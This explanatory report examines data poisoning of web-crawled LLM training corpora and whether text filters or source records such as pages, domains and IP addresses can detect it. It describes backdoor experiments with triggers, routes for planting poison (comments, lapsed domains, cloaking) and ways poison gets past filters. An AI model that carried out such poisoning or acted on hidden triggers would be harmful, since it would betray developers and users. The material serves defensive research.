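# Detecting data poisoning in web-scraped training corpora and the role of IP-based tracing

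## How web pages become training data and what is recorded about their source

Data poisoning means placing content where developers will use it for training, in order to change or damage the resulting model. Developers train large language models mostly on text that automated programs, called crawlers, collect from the public web. Almost anyone can publish there, so an attacker needs no access to the company that builds the model. The organisations that crawl, filter or publish text for training (training-data providers) therefore have reason to look for planted documents. How much they need to know about a document's origin is disputed. The text alone may be enough, or they may need to know the page and domain, the server that delivered it, or the person behind it.

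Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published one planted document from a laboratory experiment. It contains an ordinary sentence about how plant cells take up inorganic phosphate, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and a long run of random words and symbols in several languages. A model trained on enough documents of this kind produces gibberish whenever the bracketed word appears in a prompt, and normal text otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it a trigger.

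The experimenters added their documents directly to the training data. The same text on a website would have had to be collected and then remain after text extraction, filtering and deduplication before a model was trained on it. Different organisations carry out these steps.

### From a web page to a training corpus

The largest free collection of crawled pages comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023. The organization's database of known web addresses then held about 25 billion entries. The director said they stopped each crawl at around three billion pages because going further would bring in more junk.

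Common Crawl chooses pages mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a domain. In the measure's standard form, the score of a domain x is the sum, over every other domain y, of 1/d(y, x), where d(y, x) is the number of links one must follow to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, and a domain two steps away adds a half. Each page starts with its domain's score, and Common Crawl then prioritizes pages that are new or that it has not fetched for a while. It is more likely to crawl domains with high scores, and it collects more pages from them. A poisoner therefore has poor odds of getting a page collected from a new site that nobody links to, and much better odds with a page on an old, well-linked site.

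The crawler stores each page's HTML in WARC files, a standard format for web archives, and Common Crawl also publishes plain text extracted from it. Makers of training corpora then work from this data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and 100% for DCLM and FineWeb, three openly published corpora. Baack names Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as large companies with their own crawlers.

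Graf and colleagues also measured how much the later steps throw away. They took pages with comment sections from a crawl of late 2025, swapped test text into the comments in a simulation, and ran the pages through tools from the Dolma 3 pipeline:

- An extraction program turned the HTML into plain text and discarded menus and other furniture. Of the test comments, 71.9% came through.
- Rule-based filters removed pages with blocklisted addresses, unsuitable length, too many symbols or too much repetition, and passed 28.8% of the pages.
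- A language filter kept pages that a classifier rated more than 65% likely to be English and that contained at least two common function words. It passed 40.4% of the remainder.
- A quality classifier, with a separate threshold for each topic, passed 47.1% of what was left.

Multiplying the three filtering rates shows that about 5.5% of pages remain, or one in eighteen. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. None of the filters tests for poison. They remove a page because it is in Portuguese, is too short, or resembles the wrong sort of prose, so a planted page without those faults stays in.

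The developer's software then splits the remaining text into tokens (words and word fragments), mixes it with text from other sources, and adjusts the model step by step to predict each next token. Ordinarily, the model is trained only on the text, and any information the provider has about the page's origin stays in the provider's files.

Common Crawl deliberately does very little filtering. Its director told Baack that any pages the organisation removed might be valuable to somebody, such as a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in some country. He said that classifying content was "sort of up to the downstream user". He also objected to "ripping pages out of the internet" to alter what a model does, and thought that people should intervene where they use the data. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains that this policy fits poorly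 with the needs of AI developers, who cannot train on the raw archive and so choose among filtered versions.

Common Crawl makes an exception for spam. Some operators run large networks of interlinked junk pages, known as domain parks, which can trap a crawler until they make up most of a crawl. Staff watch for these and intervene manually because automatic detection is unreliable. They do this to keep the crawl diverse, however, and a few hundred planted pages would be too few to affect its diversity.

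Each corpus maker decides separately what to remove, and Baack notes that the makers of popular filtered versions do not update their filters after publication. If one team discovers a poisoned page, the page remains in the archive and in every corpus that others have already built from it.

### Poison, spam, error and bias

Much of the bad text on the web is spam, error or bias rather than poison. Spammers write for search engines and potential buyers, and any damage to a language model is a side effect. Errors are unintentional, but a page saved in the wrong character encoding can look much like the random half of the phosphate document. Bias is a skew in what people write or in what a crawler collects, and it can arise without anyone planning it. Common Crawl's skew towards English, which Baack attributes partly to the location of its servers in the United States, is one example.

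Poisoning differs from all of these in its intent, which nobody can read from a document. The same string of gibberish could be an attack, a database fault, or an illustration in an article about attacks. This may not matter much to a provider that only wants to keep its corpus clean, since it can delete gibberish without asking who wrote it. But intent does matter to anyone who wants to say that a poisoning took place, warn other providers about a source, or hold somebody responsible.

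Poisoned text can reach a crawler by several routes:

- An attacker can publish it on sites of their own.
- An attacker can buy a domain whose previous owner let it lapse, and inherit its links and its place in existing lists of pages. When a dataset's maker has already inspected those pages, researchers call the later change split-view poisoning.
- An attacker can edit or comment on other people's sites. With a site such as Wikipedia, the edit can be timed just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the archive keeps it even if moderators undo it soon afterwards (frontrunning poisoning).
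- An attacker who runs a server can deliver the poisoned version of a page only to crawlers, a practice known as cloaking.

These routes leave different traces. In the first two, the attacker controls the domain, while an edit or comment appears on a domain whose owner may be innocent.

### How many documents an attacker needs

The phosphate document comes from a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents as models grow, and the number would soon become unrealistic. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number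 of poisoned documents.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from a genuine text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens. The poisoned documents would all have differed, so a search for identical copies would not have caught them.

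The team tested the backdoor by having each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so fluent text scores low and gibberish scores high. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents were enough even though their share of the training tokens fell more than twentyfold, from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

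"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the curves were not identical. With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes largely overlapped. With 250, the attack took effect latest in the smallest model and raised its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the others, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that required less computing power. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and trained it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text in the mixture from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. In fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful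 requests at a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result.

The team did not fine-tune the models it trained from scratch, so it is unknown whether their backdoors would have survived fine-tuning. Further clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. Producing gibberish and changing language are also simple behaviours, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting pages into a training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

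*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the figure of 250 without directly repeating the experiment. The team, which shares two members with the earlier one, attempted something harder. They tried to make an AI agent that operates a computer run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, and they tested for this after all fine-tuning was complete. They counted a task as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs, across models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, the highest rate was 1.4%, in a run on a 4-billion-parameter model. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, the rate for models of that size was 10.5% with one kind of trigger and 92.7% with another.

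It is unclear from this whether the harder behaviour or the fine-tuning raised the number of documents required. The tests with few documents were also run only once each, and the results vary widely. 50,000 documents gave 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model but 20.8% in a smaller one trained on less text. Still, it would be a mistake to quote 250 as the number of documents needed for any backdoor.

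The effect of model size is also less settled than the headline finding suggests. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable at the same share of poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor and found the opposite after fine-tuning. The tuned model kept about 40% of the poison's original effect at 65 million parameters, but less than 15% at 709 million. The results may differ because teaching a mild preference is different from teaching a fixed command, but nobody appears to have tested both in the same models.

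The poisoned share of the training data does matter for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean models on clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and both C and a change with model size and the stage of training. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs a large volume of poisoned data, which is comparatively easy to notice.

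Backdoors are harder to detect. In a crawl of three billion pages, 250 poisoned documents are one page in twelve million. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall, meaning it would have to catch almost every planted page. The arithmetic partly supports this conclusion. If a filter catches 95% of planted pages, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant 5,000. That takes more work and increases the risk of exposure, but is still feasible with automated tools.

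### What the crawler writes down

Information about where pages came from could help find a few hundred bad ones among three billion without reading them all. For every page it fetches, Common Crawl keeps a crawl record, which contains the stored copy and a short header about the fetch. If someone had published the phosphate document on a gardening site, the main fields might look as follows, with invented values.

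| Field | Illustrative value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| WARC-Target-URI | www.example.org/soil/phosphate.html | The web address that the crawler requested |
| WARC-Date | 2026-05-14, 09:32:07 UTC | The time of the fetch |
| WARC-IP-Address | 192.0.2.44 | The internet address of the server that delivered the page |
| WARC-Payload-Digest | sha1:3QF7…K2TD | A checksum computed from the page's content |

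The target address contains a domain and a host, which are easy to confuse. The domain is example.org, which its owner has registered and can sell. The host is www.example.org, one named service under that domain. The owner could add another host, such as shop.example.org, and run it on a different machine. On large blogging platforms, thousands of customers publish under one domain, so pages that share a domain may have different authors.

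The server address is the IP address from which the crawler received the page. One server can deliver many unrelated sites, and a site can move to another server overnight. Each address belongs to an autonomous system (AS), a block of internet addresses that one network operator runs under an identifying number. The crawl record has no field for the AS, so an analyst has to look it up in routing data, preferably from the day of the fetch, since blocks of addresses change hands.

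Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), a service that delivers their pages from its own machines. The crawler then records one of the CDN's IP addresses instead of the address of the site's own server.

The checksum changes completely if a page changes by a single character, so two captures with equal checksums almost certainly hold the same content. Common Crawl suggests using it to spot duplicate captures. It can also show that a page changed between two crawls, although many harmless pages change daily because they display the date or rotate their advertisements.

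### Server, contributor and crawler addresses

Three IP addresses belonging to different parties are involved, and discussions of "tracing the IP address" often confuse them. Suppose that the gardening site is honest and that a stranger posted the phosphate text there as a comment. The contributor address is the one from which the stranger, or a program acting for them, posted the comment. The site may have logged it, but the crawler never receives it, so neither Common Crawl nor any corpus maker can recover it from the crawl. The crawl record contains the server address, which here leads to the gardening site or its hosting company. The crawler address is the one from which Common Crawl sends its requests. It is visible to every site the crawler visits, which makes cloaking possible.

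WARC-IP-Address therefore always records the address that delivered the page. This address may lead to equipment the attacker rents if they run the site, but if they only left a comment on someone else's site, it leads to a party uninvolved in the attack.

### Searching the records

Common Crawl's archive is too large for most people to read through, so in practice they rely on its indexes. *Accessing WARC files via SQL* (Nagel, 2019) introduced the more powerful one, a table that users can query by criteria such as language and file type as well as by web address. Sebastian Nagel, Common Crawl's engineer, built it because WARC files are awkward to search directly. A month's table takes up about 300 gigabytes, and scanning all of it on Amazon's query service cost about $1.50 in September 2025.

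The table has no column for the server address. AlexAR (2023), in *Best approach to get IP address and hostname from robotstxt*, complained about this on Common Crawl's mailing list, and Nagel agreed that it was a pity. The organisation renamed the table in June 2026, but Common Crawl's *The Columnar Index Is Now the URL Index* (2026) states that the data and the schema stayed the same. The column list in Common Crawl's *URL Index*, the guide to the renamed table, covers the web address, the host, the registered domain, the time of the fetch, the checksum and the position of the record in the archive, but still not the server address.

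An investigator who already suspects a particular page can get round this easily. The index gives the name of the archive file and the record's exact position in it, so the investigator can fetch that one record and read WARC-IP-Address from its header. Someone starting from a published corpus can do the same, even if the corpus omits the server address, as long as its makers kept each document's web address and noted which crawl it came from. If they dropped the web address, a reader has only the text and would have to search the archive for a match.

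Tracing from a server to its pages takes much more work. An investigator who has found one poisoned page may want to know what else came from the same server, but there is no server-address column to query, so somebody has to build the list from the raw records. Nagel pointed to a script that Common Crawl had already published for this purpose, and to a shortcut. Before visiting a site, the crawler fetches its robots.txt file, in which the owner states which pages crawlers should leave alone, and Common Crawl stores these files separately. They came to about 150 gigabytes per crawl in 2023, and Nagel estimated that one modest machine in the right data centre could extract their server addresses in less than a day. This would produce a table of hosts and server addresses for a whole crawl, though the address that delivered robots.txt may differ from the one that delivered a given page.

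## The case for judging the text alone

One view is that a provider does not need to know where a page came from, so building a table of servers is not worth the trouble. A model is trained on text, so two identical documents affect it in the same way whether a student, a spammer or an intelligence agency wrote them. If a filter could reliably recognise harmful text, the source would be irrelevant.

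Blocking a domain stops only one site, whereas a text filter also catches copies of the poisoned text elsewhere, including those that strangers post on legitimate sites. The filter works even on corpora whose makers discarded the web addresses, and it does not require anyone to establish the writer's intent. The provider also collects no records about hosts or contributors, so it has none to leak or misread.

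Whether a good enough filter exists is harder to say, because the available methods measure quite different things.

### Looking for odd text

The filters that take the least compute are rules like those in the Dolma 3 pipeline, which mostly count features of the text. A page of random characters is likely to fail on symbols or word length, and a page with one phrase pasted hundreds of times will fail on repetition. The pipeline does not rely on text alone, because its rules include a blocklist of web addresses that filters pages by source.

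A language classifier uses the words and word fragments on a page. It can remove a page that is mostly a jumble of scripts, but it lets through fluent English regardless of content.

Developers train quality classifiers on text they consider good, often text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value, so the scores measure resemblance to that text rather than truth. In one simulation by Graf and colleagues, a page with a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

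Souly and colleagues used perplexity to recognise gibberish in a model's output, but a provider can also use it to filter training data. The provider runs each document through an existing model and discards those that the model predicts very poorly. Suppose that ordinary prose has an average negative log-probability of 2.2 per token, which gives a perplexity of e^2.2, or about 9, and that each random token has a negative log-probability of 10. If half of a 500-token document is random, the average rises to 6.1 and the perplexity to about 450. If only ten tokens are random, the average is 2.36 and the perplexity about 10.5, which many harmless pages would exceed.

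A perplexity filter should therefore catch documents like the phosphate example, where gibberish takes up much of the text, but miss a short trigger in a page of normal prose. If the provider computed the score over short windows instead of whole documents, the filter would catch more triggers but also wrongly flag more part numbers, chemical formulas and unusual names.

### Comparing documents with each other

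A single false claim in a corpus does little harm, but hundreds of coordinated ones may do a lot. A filter that scores documents one at a time cannot detect the coordination, so some methods analyze the whole corpus.

Deduplication removes copies, in its simplest form by keeping one document from each group with equal checksums. Looser versions compare overlapping passages and also remove near-copies. Deduplication works against an attacker who publishes the same page on a thousand sites. It is much less effective when the copied text sits inside other people's pages, because the same comment under two different articles produces two different documents. Attackers can also easily vary the text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write each poisoned document by combining one of 10,000 topics with one of up to 50 styles.

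Another option is to look for the trigger, a string that is rare in normal text but recurs in unrelated documents. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concrete triggers from meta-triggers. A concrete trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as inserting the letters "cf". A meta-trigger is a property of the text, such as a particular sentence structure or subject. A string search can find only concrete triggers, and unknown ones are far harder to find than known ones because three billion pages contain a vast number of harmless strings that occur on 250 of them, such as the slogan of a local newspaper.

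Hu and colleagues made the search harder still. One of their triggers was a family of ordinary file paths containing a company's name, and many of their documents described, in normal technical prose, what should happen when such a path appears. They argue that this leaves little for a filter to detect. However, they added the documents to an already filtered corpus, so the experiment did not measure how many a filter would have caught. Every document also had to contain the attacker's command with the same web address in it, so a search for rare strings that recur might find that address even if it missed the trigger.

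### Poison that does not contain what it teaches

All of these searches assume that the planted text contains the behaviour it is meant to teach. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that it need not. The team had a benign purpose, which was to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained a model on it, by teaching the model a secret response to a secret prompt. If the dataset contained the secret itself, the developer could stop the model from repeating it word for word, so the team looked for other text that would teach the secret without containing it.

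Each piece of training text produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make that text more likely. The team computed the gradient for the secret prompt and response on a model it had already trained. It then adjusted the tokens of an unrelated text until that text's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. Training a new model on the adjusted text makes it more likely to give the secret response to the secret prompt, although neither appears in its training data.

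To test for the secret, the owner gives the suspect model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among, say, the model's 20 most likely predictions. The response tokens are chosen at random, so the chance of a hit in a model that never saw the dataset is 20 divided by the vocabulary size, or about 1 in 2,500 per token with the experiment's vocabulary of 49,136. In a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the team found so many hits across four five-token responses that the probability of getting them by chance was about 10^-55. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the model's benchmark scores did not noticeably change.

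No search for the trigger or the behaviour could find this poison, because the poisoned texts contain neither. The sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print is a string of disconnected words and names, although Graf and colleagues cite the work as showing that malicious behaviour can come from benign-looking data. A quality classifier from Nvidia rated every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also inserted the texts repeatedly, so deduplication would have reduced their number.

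Bouaziz and colleagues say that a perplexity filter would also remove the texts. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 but no value for clean text, and 8.6 would be unremarkable for ordinary English. The figure may be a logarithm, in which case the texts were extremely improbable. Either way, indirect poisoning currently gets past one kind of text filter but not another. The attacker also needs a lot of computing power and must know the target model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The researchers expect that further work could make the texts less conspicuous, and a fluent version would be a serious problem for anyone relying on content alone.

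### Matching against known propaganda

Well-written propaganda has few features that these filters can detect, but it can still be recognised if somebody has already collected examples. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Its reference collections were 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

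Their software split each document into words and listed every run of five consecutive words. It then compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two documents share no runs and 1 when they have the same runs in the same proportions. If no run repeats within either document, the similarity is k/√(mn), where m and n are the numbers of runs in the two documents and k is the number they share. The researchers counted a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match.

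When a page contains a complete script, k equals m and the similarity becomes √(m/n), which stays above 0.2 until the page is 25 times as long as the script. The method can therefore find a copied article among menus, advertisements and other stories. But changing every fifth word leaves no run of five words intact, which reduces the similarity to zero. The method would also miss a translation.

Of the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning plenary sessions of the Communist Party's Central Committee, 24% matched.

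Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a blocklist of official sites would have left most of the copied material in place. This is probably the best evidence for judging the text alone. The project's website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, adds that two of the five collections that make up CulturaX lack reliable web addresses, which leaves about 48 million Chinese-language documents that no domain list could sort. Text matching worked on them as well as on the rest.

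Such text is worth finding because it can change a model's answers. Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents and asked it about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than those of the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on random Chinese web pages or on other state-controlled news about similar events had a similar but smaller effect. Nobody knows how closely this experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

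A match shows that two documents share wording, but it cannot show which copied from the other or whether both used a third source. It also does not show that anyone was trying to influence a model. Waight and colleagues think the effect so far has been unintentional. A critic who quotes a script at length could produce the same kind of match as a newspaper that reprints it.

The method also needs reference text, and collecting it took the kind of source research that a text filter is supposed to avoid. Someone had to establish that the government had written those half a million articles before anyone could search for copies. Larger collections are becoming available. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) offers 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora, which could serve as reference text for many more languages. Such tools are needed outside China too, as DFRLab's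 *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pro-Kremlin propaganda sites in Common Crawl. However, a reference collection cannot help detect claims invented after it was compiled.

### A test with planted comments

The most direct test of text filters on uncatalogued material is the simulation by Graf and colleagues, who followed planted comments through a real pipeline. They scanned 181,857 pages, sampled from 200 Common Crawl archive files, for the code of comment platforms and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped in short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words in all. Text extraction kept 71.9% of these planted comments, and about 5.5% of the pages passed the filters.

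The probability that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus is the product of the three rates:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). This figure counts every page the attacker tries, including the 96.6% that have no comments. An attacker who could skip those pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

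In a separate count, the team found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. It is unclear whether the 3.4% includes pages that require an account. If it does, an attacker without accounts would succeed about 0.03% of the time and need more than 800,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to a million attempts feasible with automated tools.

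They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). This comparison needs some care because the first figure is a share of crawled pages, calculated by assuming that somebody has posted on every page with comments, while the second is a share of a finished corpus.

The filters passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages, but they passed only 7.2% of the same pages with their natural comments in place. They would have discarded most of these pages anyway, so the 5.5% does not mean that they detect 94.5% of poison. Poisoned pages survived about three-quarters as often as untouched ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant.

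The likely reason is that the filters score a document as a whole, and 37.5 words are a small part of an article with its other comments. This explanation fits another of the team's experiments, in which a language model revised the planted comments over several rounds using the filter results as feedback, and survival did not significantly improve. If the filters' decision depends mainly on the rest of the page, the wording of the comment will seldom change it.

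The team tested posting only on its own local copies of WordPress, the publishing software behind 85% of the pages with comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed their users. The planted comments never had to pass a spam filter or a moderator, so the true success rate is probably lower. The filtering rates come from a single pipeline and may not hold for a laboratory with its own crawler and stricter rules. They also apply to English text. In a language with fewer web pages, the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the available text, which the team considers a particular risk for people building models in those languages.

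Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Either method could rely on the structure of the page, without information about who posted. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through comments but would also discard a lot of genuine conversation. Separate filtering would keep more of that conversation, but a fluent malicious comment might well pass the filter.

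The structure of a web page can keep advertisers' text out of a corpus without anyone having to identify the advertisers. Advertisements, like comments, let outsiders put text on other people's sites, but Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. The team then revisited 10,000 pages with software that does. In 76% of the slots, the advertisement appeared in a separate frame whose contents the browser keeps apart from the page. Another 5.6% contained text, but only links that Google had generated automatically and fragments of code. Advertisers' wording did not reach the extracted text on any of these pages.

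### What the surviving comments do to a model

A filter that misses some poison may still be adequate if the poison it misses does no harm. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models of five sizes on web text mixed with comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair of companies, using 40 as poison and 20 for testing. A model's score is the percentage of cases in which it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

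The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The tuned models were fine-tuned on clean conversations.

| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
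| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly worked at every model size. At the lower dose, its effect grew with model size. The largest model was trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest, and therefore twenty times as much poison. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

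After fine-tuning, the larger models retained very little of the bias, though differences of one or two points are hard to interpret with only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The result is mildly reassuring for a provider whose filters let some biased comments through, at least if the developer later fine-tunes the model.

The experiment also favoured the attacker by repeating the same forty short texts. They had to appear at least a dozen times each to make up even 0.001% of the smallest model's training data, and far more often at higher doses. Deduplication that compared passages rather than whole pages might have removed most of the copies, and a real attacker would have to vary the wording to avoid this.

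The team tried three formats for the poison: a transcript between a user and an assistant, a question and answer marked "Q" and "A", and the same text with no labels. A simple rule could remove the transcripts, while the unlabelled version looks like any other comment. All three were about equally effective before tuning, but afterwards the unlabelled version had no measurable effect in the largest model. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the poison that was harder to filter worked better. Documents in ordinary prose succeeded 92.7% of the time, while transcripts with the same trigger and model size succeeded only 3.2% of the time. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command rather than a preference.

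### What rewriting removes

Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to improve the prose. This acts as a text filter, but unlike most text filters, it changes documents instead of discarding them. Graf and colleagues planted four types of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

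Random characters survived in only 1.2% of the documents, and poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The third type of poison was answers to harmful requests, with a trigger in the question. The harmful content survived in 70% of these documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, so the backdoor would mostly have been broken. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

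Rewriting is therefore a strong defence against gibberish and odd triggers. It does little against planted claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them. A trigger made of ordinary words might also survive rewriting better than a strange string, though this experiment did not test one.

The other methods have much the same limits. Text filters are good at removing exact copies, already catalogued passages and documents that are mostly noise, but poor at removing a fluent, original comment recommending a Citroën. It is hard to see how they could improve, because an enthusiastic owner and a paid campaigner might write exactly the same words. A strict enough provider could delete both, but only by removing all opinions about cars from the corpus.

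### False alarms when poison is rare

Even a filter that does recognise a type of poison will make mistakes, and their importance depends on how rare the poison is. Let π be the share of documents that are poisoned, r the share of poisoned documents that the filter flags, and f the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

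The following calculation is illustrative, and its error rates do not come from any real filter. Suppose that the filter catches 95% of poison and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. In a crawl of three billion pages with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 238 poisoned pages and three million clean ones. The same filter would give very different results at other rates of poisoning:

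| Share of documents that are poisoned | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|
| 250 in three billion | about 1 in 12,600 |
| 1 in 200,000 | about 1 in 210 |
| 1.64% | about 94 in 100 |

The middle row uses the lowest rate at which Hu and colleagues tested their backdoor, treating their share of tokens as a share of documents. The last row uses the proportion of Chinese-language documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media. At that level nearly every flag is correct, so an error rate that is acceptable in a search for widespread propaganda could make the results of a search for a backdoor useless to a human reviewer. Checking the three million flagged pages at one minute each would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

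Requiring two filters to flag a page reduces false alarms. If the second filter had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both would flag about 3,000 clean pages and 226 poisoned ones, few enough for a small team to read. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because a page with a damaged character encoding would probably fail tests of perplexity, language and quality together.

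False positives are a much smaller problem for a provider that deletes flagged pages without reading them. Three million pages are 0.1% of the crawl, and ordinary quality filters discard far more than that. Most developers would probably accept the losses, although they would fall unevenly, because dialects, small languages, chemical formulas and articles that quote examples of poisoning are more likely to look suspicious than a typical news story.

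Even if deleting clean text does little harm, a stricter threshold helps only if the filter's score correlates with poison. Random characters score badly, so a stricter threshold removes more of them. The scores of fluent poisoned comments appear to depend mostly on the rest of the page, so a provider that tightened the threshold enough to discard half of its remaining corpus would remove only about half of these comments. An attacker could make up the difference by posting twice as many.

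## The case for recording pages and domains

A provider that cannot recognise fluently written poisoned text from its wording can still check where the text came from. On this view, it should know which page and domain each document came from, when the crawler fetched it, and whether the page has changed since, but it does not need to know who runs the server.

The crawl record already contains most of the page and domain information, so keeping it takes little extra work, and it allows checks that no text filter can make. A provider can notice that a page changed after somebody inspected it. It can also exclude everything from a source with a bad history, including the well-written parts. If researchers expose a propaganda site two years after a corpus is released, the provider can find the site's pages, drop them from the next version, and tell developers which older versions contain them.

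The server address seems less useful for these purposes because it can change while the text stays the same, and it may belong to a CDN.

### Buying a lapsed domain

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* what can go wrong when nobody checks whether a page has changed. They studied image datasets whose makers publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each. The makers don't store the images because that would be expensive and could raise privacy or copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later.

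Domain registrations are short-term, and if an owner stops paying, anybody can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will receive the new image. This attack is called split-view poisoning. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list of image addresses.

To measure the risk, the team used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 bought a year's control of roughly 41,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

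The table covers the ten datasets and three others that appeared after the paper's first release. The last column is based on the paper's 2024 version. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file's exact contents.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) | Cryptographic hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
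| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | not measured | No |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | not measured | No |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured | No |
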